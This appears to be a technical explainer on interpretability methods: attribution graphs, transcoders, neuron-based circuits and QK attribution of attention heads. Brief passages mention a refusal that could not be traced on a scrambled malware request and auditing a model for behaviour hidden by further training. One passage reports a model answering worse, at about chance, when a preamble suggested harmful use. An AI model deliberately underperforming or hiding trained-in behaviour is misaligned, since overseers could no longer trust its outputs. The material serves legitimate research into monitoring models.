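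All scores start at 0, so every component has the same mask value, $k$ divided by the number of components. With random budgets, the first step therefore averages gradients along the straight line between the two runs, which links the method to Integrated Gradients. After that, high-ranked components keep more of their values than others. Training adjusts each score while many components are altered at once, so the method can detect joint effects that patching single components would miss.

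The method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, while the runner-up averaged 1.95. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 45.9% to 343.0% across model-task combinations. In the researchers' own tests on the public data, it beat every other method they tried by a statistically significant margin. Training separate masks for many circuit sizes, as two older methods require, took about fifty times as much computation and produced worse results.

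The score of 5.6 is a CPR. A circuit that behaved exactly like the model at every size would score about 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits preferred the right answer several times more strongly than the full model does. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the two heads in GPT-2 small. This is a good result if the aim is to find what helps with the task, but a poor description of what the model does, since an average CPR of 5.6 implies an average CMD of at least 4.6, while a random order gets about 0.7.

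Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit, which lets very high values at some circuit sizes hide low ones at others. They also criticise it for measuring area on a linear scale, which lets large circuits dominate. Half of the area lies between circuits with 50% and 100% of the connections, where even adding connections in random order yields about 0.25, because $f$ must reach 1 once the circuit includes everything.

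They therefore propose a measure called compactness, which records how often the circuit still prefers the original answer and gives each tenfold increase in circuit size the same weight. A circuit scores no higher for preferring that answer more strongly than the full model does. On this measure, the lead largely disappears. Matryoshka Attribution was ahead of Integrated Gradients for some types of component and close behind for others. Drawing small budgets more often in training put it ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat.

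The ordering describes a whole dataset of paired prompts, not a single output. Arora and colleagues suggest training another model to score individual prompts, but leave that to future work. To use the method on the witness summary, the operator would first have to write many pairs of statements that differ in whether they mention a red light. The method would then rank the components that matter across those pairs, but that ranking might not hold for the summary that went wrong.

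## Attribution graphs from tokens through features to the output

Ameisen and colleagues designed attribution graphs to explain a single output by tracing the choice of an output token back through the model to the input tokens. Most nodes are features rather than neurons because, when the method came out in March 2025, most of the field thought single neurons were too hard to interpret. Neurons would otherwise have been the simpler choice, since every model already has them.

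### Why neurons seemed hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection, so an operator can't simply look up which neurons were active on the witness statement to see whether the model had registered a red light. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that a neuron's activation is often not zero, which makes it hard to say when the neuron is really active.

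The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction, which is a combination of many neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts if the directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

When only one concept is present, the dot product with its own direction is 1 and with each of the other two is −½, so a threshold at zero picks out the right one. But the first neuron is non-zero for all three concepts, so anyone who studied it alone would find a mixture. The scheme depends on the concepts being rare, because if all three occur together, their vectors add up to zero and the information is lost.

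To recover such directions, researchers train a second network called a sparse dictionary, whose units are the features. It has many more units than its input vector has dimensions, often 32 times as many or more, and its training allows only a few of them to be active at once. One type, the sparse autoencoder, learns to reproduce its input vector. Another, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can stand in for the layer.

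### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Let $r^{\ell}$ be the vector that the MLP layer in layer $\ell$ reads at some position. The feature activations are

$$u^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\bigl(r^{\ell}\, W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\bigr)$$

where JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The predicted MLP output adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

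$$\hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} u^{\ell'}\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$$

Training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat m^{\ell} - m^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\bigl(c\, \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, u_i^{\ell}\bigr)$$

The first term of the training loss is the error in predicting the real outputs $m^{\ell}$. The second is a penalty on active features. Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ stands for everything feature $i$ writes, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings. Because tanh levels off, a very active feature is penalized only slightly more than a moderately active one, so training mainly reduces how many features are active.

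The researchers trained dictionaries for two models. For an 18-layer research model, the largest dictionary had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. To label a feature, they read the texts on which it is most active and looked at which output tokens it makes more likely.

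Substituting these features for all the MLP layers gave the researchers a replacement model that could run on its own. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out easy tokens, on which the match might be better. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still cites 50% as the result for full replacement. That rate is poor for a model that an operator would have to trust in place of the original. One reason is that each layer's input includes the earlier replacements' output, so errors can compound.

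### Building a graph for one prompt

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They keep the attention patterns from the original model's run, fix the factors by which each component rescales its input, and add an error term at every layer and position:

$$e_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} - \hat m_i^{\ell}$$

The result is the local replacement model, which gives exactly the same logits as the original model on this prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the logits match because the error nodes absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. They would match just as exactly with a useless dictionary, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

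The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features at particular positions, error nodes and output logits. With attention and rescaling fixed, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold, and everything between one feature and the next is a matter of adding and multiplying. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$E_{s \to t} = u_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $u_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight, which gives the direct effect on the target's input of one unit of source activation. It sums every route from the vectors that the source writes to the vector that the target reads, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads.

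As an invented example, suppose a feature at the word "light" in the witness statement has an activation of 3, and two heads copy from that position to the last one with attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1. If what they copy has dot products of 0.8 and 1 with the target's reading direction, the virtual weight is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the edge is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$.

An edge's weight is a gradient times an activation, much like a score in attribution patching. In attribution patching the product is an estimate, because the model is nonlinear between the original and patched activations. In the local replacement model, everything before a feature's activation threshold is linear, so the edges into the feature add up exactly to its input. One backward pass per target node computes all of its incoming edges. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

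### From edges to token influence

To find out how much each input token matters for the output, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target node, so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

Suppose the graph for "red" in the summary has only one feature, for a car at a traffic light, and one error node. The logit gets 0.6 of its input from the feature and 0.4 from the error node. The feature gets 0.75 of its input from the word "red" in the statement and 0.25 from "light". Multiplying along the paths gives "red" an influence of $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$ and "light" an influence of $0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15$. The other 0.40 ends at the error node, which has no inputs, so nobody can trace it further.

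For larger graphs, a matrix does the same work. With the nodes in the order "red", "light", feature, error and logit, and one row per target, the example becomes

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0.6 & 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the influence matrix, which adds up paths of every length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

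CAGE uses the same sum to trace influence through generated text, but here the nodes are inside the model. In the example, $A^2$ contains only the two-step influences 0.45 and 0.15, and $A^3$ is zero. The last row of $B$ is therefore (0.45, 0.15, 0.6, 0.4, 0). If the graph covers several possible output tokens, the method averages their rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches back to the input tokens, here $0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60$. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* defines the more lenient graph completeness score as the average share of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the logit. In the example, the logit (weight 1) has a share of 0.6 and the feature (weight 0.6) has a share of 1, so the score is $(0.6 + 0.6)/1.6 = 0.75$.

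The gap between the scores widens as paths get longer. If every node in a chain gets 20% of its input from errors, the graph completeness score stays at 0.8, but after five steps only $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$ of the influence reaches the tokens.

The true influence of the word "red" can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.85, because the graph doesn't show what the untraced 0.40 depends on. That 0.40 belongs to an error node, which stands for real computation in an MLP layer. The computation may depend entirely on "red", which would bring the word's influence to 0.85, or it may depend on another word or on what the model learned in training. An operator therefore can't conclude from the graph that 40% of the model's error came from somewhere other than the statement.

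Taking absolute values also loses the sign. Suppose the feature's signed edges are +3 from "red" and −1 from "light". The shares are still 0.75 and 0.25, and "light" still has an influence of 0.15, although it works against the feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but that hides the opposition, as it does in CAGE. The operator has to check the signed edges to find out whether a token supported or opposed an output.

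### Pruning

Real graphs are too large to read whole, so the software prunes them. It ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total, then removes weak edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, with a limit of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. To measure the loss, Ameisen and colleagues recalculate the scores with the removed nodes counted as errors. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model continues with "SG", they report:

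| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes take time to understand, so the researchers then group features with similar roles. They do this by hand because no automatic grouping they tried was good enough. Some grouping is unavoidable, because dictionaries tend to split a concept into many narrow features. For example, in a set of twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during", no feature was active on every prompt. A diagram with five or six labelled boxes therefore depends partly on human judgement, and two analysts could draw it differently.

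### The acronym

A second acronym is a good test of token influence because each letter clearly comes from a particular word. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the single token "DAG".

The graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" activate features that promote an acronym with D in the right place, and "Analytics" and "Group" do the same for A and G. These letter features activate features for the whole of "DAG", which raise its logit. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym begins with N. Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of a group of features and measuring the change in the others. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the group for "DA". Reversing the group for A in the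 middle of an acronym had only a minor effect on the output, but the effect was clear when the intervention was five times as strong. That group contains one feature, whereas the group for D contains six.

"National" has almost no influence on the logit in this graph. This is partly correct, since the N is already in the prompt and "DAG" does not contain it. But the researchers suspect that "National" also affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't show this effect. A token with low influence in an attribution graph may therefore still matter to the output. Deleting the word and running the model again lets the attention patterns change too, so an operator who wants to rule out a sentence as a cause needs that test as well.

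### How closely the graphs match the model

The scores depend heavily on the type of dictionary. On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which ends in "telephone", two dictionaries of 10 million features gave these results:

| Dictionary | Graph completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

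The graph completeness scores are nearly equal, so the difference in the replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of its path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40. These are close to the reported replacement scores, although the path lengths come from a different prompt.

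High scores mean that the features cover much of the computation, but the features might still work differently from the model's own MLP layers. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the predicted influence. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement is expected because the graph and the experiment use the same weights. While the attention patterns stay fixed, switching off a feature is nearly certain to change the features that receive direct input from it. The effects on features further along are a better test of the graph.

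The local replacement model matches the original model less closely as the effects of a change pass through more layers. Researchers made small changes inside both models and compared the effects on later layers. One layer on, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences compounded over more layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. A short chain of features is therefore more credible than a long one. Larger dictionaries matched the original model slightly less well in this test, although they reconstruct the MLP outputs better.

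*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude Haiku 3.5 and treats the graphs as hypotheses to test on the model. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contains features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Input-token scores could have identified "Dallas" and "capital", but not the intermediate step through Texas. The graph also has direct edges from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

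Lindsey and colleagues, who know the method best, informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, but an operator has to trace whichever output went wrong, and the method may not work on it.

Cross-layer transcoders can also make a path look shorter than it is in the model. Suppose a model works out Texas from Dallas in layer 5 and Austin from Texas in layer 10. A cross-layer feature that reads "Dallas" in layer 1 can write both results, so Austin appears to come straight from Dallas. The sparsity penalty favors this because it takes one active feature instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model with a known circuit that cross-layer transcoders can rewrite multi-step circuits as sums of single steps. Ameisen and colleagues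 found a possible case on the Copenhagen prompt. Separate transcoders revealed features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph does not show this interaction.

Separate transcoders have a version of the problem too. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, describes a toy network that uses two neurons to compute a number's absolute value, and a transcoder trained on it that can produce its outputs by a different mechanism. A missing middle step does little harm when identifying which input tokens mattered, as long as both versions begin at the same token, but it matters much more when explaining how the model got from the statement to the error.

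### Error nodes and suppressed features

Error nodes dominate some graphs almost completely. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request with misspelled words and scrambled capitalization, which Claude Haiku 3.5 refused. Features connected with refusal were active where the answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to any part of the request. The text was unlike most of what the dictionary was trained on. A dictionary is also likely to handle other attacks and corrupted documents badly, and these are among the inputs operators most want to explain.

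Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, though an output can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Claude Haiku 3.5. Its "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a name is familiar but the model has no relevant information about the person, the name features can still suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model makes up an answer. Explaining that answer requires explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the standard graph doesn't include them.

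The researchers can add an inactive feature to the graph if they already suspect it matters. To find candidates, they compared pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as Michael Jordan and one with an unknown name such as Michael Batkin, and focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. An operator could similarly prepare a version of the witness statement that leads to a correct summary and check which features are active there but not in the original run, though this again requires a second prompt.

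### Tools for open models

Anthropic's models are not open to outsiders, so at first only its own staff could draw these graphs. In May 2025, the company released the method as a free library called circuit-tracer (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, Anthropic, 2025). Members of its Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, wrote the software, and Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b were among the first models it supported. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a version that needs no programming. According to Neuronpedia, the non-profit EleutherAI and the company Goodfire have independently implemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings.

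According to Hanna and colleagues, circuit-tracer handles models with up to 14 billion parameters on a single graphics processor. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. It can also explain the difference between two logits, such as "red" minus "green". The library can set any feature to a new value and let the model continue generating text, so users can both draw a graph and test it with the same tool.

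An attribution graph requires a dictionary of features trained for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, and that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Long inputs are also an obstacle, because the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the text and the number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of that length.

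*Turn-Averaged SAEs* addresses the problem of length with dictionaries for conversations, and measures both graph scores on 300 conversations of two to six turns. Its nested dictionary had a slightly higher reconstruction error per token than an ordinary one (0.167 against 0.162) but did better on both graph scores. Low reconstruction error is therefore an unreliable criterion for choosing a dictionary for tracing.

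Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of unwanted behaviour.

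### The return to neurons

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared their features with neurons after setting weak neuron activations to zero. The remaining neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on every measure. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that circuits of neurons can be as sparse as circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. They trace the circuits with gradients and need no dictionary of features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

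In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) examined 13 open transcoders, all with a separate dictionary for each layer, to find out what transcoders add. Many features were near copies of single neurons, reading and writing in almost the same directions. Such features made up 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, but they were much rarer in early layers.

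The remaining features were less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders on the same layer, each with a million features, and varied only the random starting values. About 22,000 features recurred in both, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activations separately). The other 98% or so depended on the starting values, although the recurring features were active more often than most. Two operators with equally good transcoders could draw graphs of the same error with largely different features in the early layers, where few features are copies of neurons.

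Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from neurons, keeping only the most active ones. Without training it performed badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found. After they trained a single matrix to correct each layer's output, its next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than the transcoders' were, though it reproduced the MLP outputs less exactly. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect what the model does. The comparison favours the neurons, because they optimised the correction for next-token probabilities, whereas transcoders usually learn only to match the MLP outputs.

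Transcoders did better than neurons on other measures. Google's open Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons when 10 to 100 units were active per token, though another type of transcoder did not. For common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was active on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the graph contained three layer 22 neurons that each had several meanings. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a cleaner representation of "red", which would be easier for an operator to read.

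In November, Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss in predicting text by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that clearly dominated. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used the descriptions to tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts are an easy comparison, so a harder test was to predict the activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the predicted ones reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by removing the neuron.

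In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata, also at Goodfire, argues more broadly that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons in the early image model. He finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. His essay and the Qwen study together support the view that the field gave up on neurons too early, but the sparsity figures come from one language model.

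inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With it included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. These counts matter for tracing. On a twelve-token prompt, 286,000 neurons per token would make more than 3 million nodes before pruning, whereas the largest dictionary for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 235 active features per token. Most of those neurons may have little to do with the output in question, as the circuit of about 100 neurons for verb agreement suggests, but the pruning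 has much more to do.

A neuron can also look more confusing than it is if researchers study only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic Fellows Program, 23 November 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or less of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but they mostly represented related concepts, so an analyst can still understand how the model produced the fact.

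In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they write. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviour hidden in a model by further training. None of this required a dictionary, so an operator with an open model but no transcoder for it can start with the model's own neurons.

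## Why the model attended to one token and not another

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, and on some prompts this leaves out the most important step. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt has a strong direct edge from the features on the earlier "Sally" to the output. The heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting" or "sad" because of "Aunt", but the graph leaves out this influence.

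A token can matter because a head copies its content, or because it directs a head's attention to another token. Deleting a token and rerunning the model measures the two effects as one combined number. Suppose the summary of the witness statement gives the second car a red light. The word "red" in the statement may have supplied the colour, while another phrase made a head attend to the red light rather than the green one. An operator who rewords the sentence about the red light could then be editing the wrong sentence.

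### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns with a method called QK attribution, after the query and the key. The method relies on the fact that the attention score before the softmax is bilinear, meaning linear in the vector at either position when the other is fixed. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of products, one for every pair of features.

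Let $M = W_Q W_K^{\top}/\sqrt{d}$ combine the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder splits the vectors at the query position $i$ and the key position $j$ into

$$x_i = \sum_a u_a f_a + b + e_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c u'_c f_c + b + e_j$$

where $u_a$ and $u'_c$ are feature activations, $f_a$ and $f_c$ are feature directions, $b$ is a constant bias, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the parts that the features fail to reproduce. Multiplying out gives the score

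$$x_i M x_j^{\top} = \sum_{a,c} u_a u'_c\, f_a M f_c^{\top} + \sum_a u_a f_a M b^{\top} + \sum_c u'_c\, b M f_c^{\top} + b M b^{\top} + r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ collects the five products that involve an error. The researchers then rank the terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

Here are some invented numbers for a head that attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally":

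| Query side | Key side | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" feature (2) | "name of an aunt or uncle" feature (1.5) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 | 3.0 |
| "Aunt" feature (2) | "first name" feature (1) | 2 × 1 × 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bias | "first name" feature (1) | 1 × 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Sally" has a score of 4. If the only other position is "sad", with a score of 1, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of $e^4/(e^4+e^1) \approx 0.95$. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the score of "Sally" falls to 1 and its weight to 0.5.

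In the real model, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. At "Sally", some heads attend back to the first "Aunt" because query-side "first name" features match key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because of the mark, and copy the name to the output. This attention to "Sally" therefore depends on the first "Aunt" through the key and on the second through the query.

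Induction heads continue repeated text by matching the current token to an earlier one and copying the token that followed it. The match doesn't have to be exact. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The query-side feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key-side feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies the line break, as in literal induction.

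To test the explanation for "Sally", Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that carried most of the information between the two tokens, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. In those heads only, they changed the strength of the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the key at "Sally", without changing the copied content. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. This is good evidence that the features directed attention to "Sally", because the name was still there to copy.

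An attention score can also combine several independent matches. When a prompt has "Aunt Mary Sue" in its first sentence and ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features in the query match "token after 'Mary'" features in the key, and features for aunts' and uncles' names separately match each other. The researchers found no strong contributions from the cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle". They call this account a great simplification because other feature pairs also contributed.

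### Which heads carried the information

QK attribution explains one head at a time, so researchers first need to know which heads carried information along an edge in the graph. In a graph made with transcoders, an edge can span many layers and pass through a chain of heads. In GPT-2 small, a path can go through any one of a layer's 12 heads or skip the layer, which gives $13^5 = 371{,}293$ possible paths across five layers.

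Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans a single layer and can pass through at most one head, though several heads may contribute in parallel. The contribution of head $h$ to the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is its head loading:

$$L_h = u_s u_t\, \bigl(f_s W_V^h W_O^h \cdot f_t\bigr)\, A^h_{ts}$$

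One method scores an edge between two features through an attention head by multiplying the features' activations, the attention weight between their positions, and how strongly the head's copy of the source feature points towards the target feature. The drawback is that edges through MLP layers are not linear, whereas with transcoders they are, so they may describe only the prompt being analyzed.

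Head loadings can expose a difference that features alone don't explain. When given a yes-or-no question, the model outputs "Yes" if asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" if asked whether it is red. In both cases, features on "banana" strongly influence the answer, and the small differences between these features don't explain why the answers differ. But the influence passes through different heads. One set attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another does when it doesn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

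There was no clear evidence that the model first identified the banana's color and then compared it with the color in the question. The same attention heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", apparently by checking whether the numbers were five apart.

### Choosing an answer from a list

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, an operator mostly wants to know why the heads attended to one option and not the others. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The original attribution graph linked the letter B in the question directly to the answer "B", but didn't show why the model chose it over A or C.

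QK attribution found "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. The heads that carried the letter forward tended to attend to these features in any context, and more so when the model had to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers weakened the features on B in one experiment, and in two others they also added them to A or to C. The model's answer changed as they moved the features, which supports the proposed mechanism. The features seemed to come from "1945" and from the phrase about the end of the war, but error nodes hid how the information got from the question to the option.

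A later experiment shows how text can change an answer through the same heads without supplying any of the answer's content. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, but the heads no longer reliably attended to the right option.

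The cause was a negative term in the attention score. A query feature for refusing and offering an alternative interacted with key features for harmful content, lowering the score by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average of 1,000 random feature pairs. The query feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features. Weakening it brought accuracy back to 93%. However, weakening the harm feature on the right option did not consistently help, and the error that the features don't account for also interacted with the refusal feature. The explanation is therefore incomplete, but the effect of weakening the query feature shows that attention was a large part of the cause.

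*correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that models can't rely only on a feature that marks an option as correct. If the options come before the question, for example, the model processes them without the information it needs to mark the correct one. The post reports that the contributions of individual heads look similar whether or not the model could use such a feature, which suggests a more general mechanism.

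Luger and colleagues also found that one of these heads contributes to labelling the sentiment of a text and to dialogue between two speakers, as well as to answering multiple-choice questions. None of the examples on which it was most active were multiple choice. In each case, it matched content that the model had marked as relevant with a query for that kind of content. The feature pairs differed between tasks, so the pair that explains the World War II answer doesn't describe how the head works in general.

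Another head the researchers studied links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". Feature pairs on individual examples suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. An operator who infers a rule from one prompt should test it on others before relying on it.

### Competition, position and scale

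QK attribution explains the score before the softmax, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. In the "Sally" example, adding a third position with a score of 7 cuts the weight on "Sally" from 0.95 to 0.05, though its own score is still 4 and splits into the same terms. A feature that adds the same amount to every position's score has no effect on attention. Researchers can compare the terms at different positions by hand, but Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to find the ones that mattered for how attention was divided among positions.

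Token position also makes attention scores harder to explain. Many models rotate the query and key by an angle that depends on position, so the score includes information that isn't in the residual stream. If a text mentions several aunts, for example, a head may favour the most recent one. Kamath and colleagues left this effect of position for later work.

With 100 active features on the query side and 100 on the key side, one head has 10,000 terms for each pair of positions, one per feature pair. A 15-token prompt has 120 pairs of positions that a head can connect, counting each token with itself, so that head has 1.2 million terms in total. *Progress on Attention*, an earlier work by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes experiments with training query and key features that interact only in fixed pairs. With the same number of active features, that would leave at most 100 terms per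 pair of positions.

Changing a single attention head often has little effect. In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues suspect that later heads compensate for the change, which is called self-repair. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads. The information may also be spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained features to imitate an attention layer and found that if they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy.

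Further training can make attention patterns simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to use sparse attention. In the sparse model, 90% of the influence on an edge came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads, on average across ten attribution graphs. This helps only operators who can retrain the model before deploying it, because a graph of the sparse version doesn't explain an output of the original.

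### Reading directions from the head's own weights

Training a dictionary for every layer is expensive. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, take the directions from the head's weights instead. A singular value decomposition writes the head's matrix as a sum of paired directions, so the attention score becomes

$$x_i M x_j^{\top} = \sum_k (x_i \cdot p_k)\,\sigma_k\,(q_k \cdot x_j)$$

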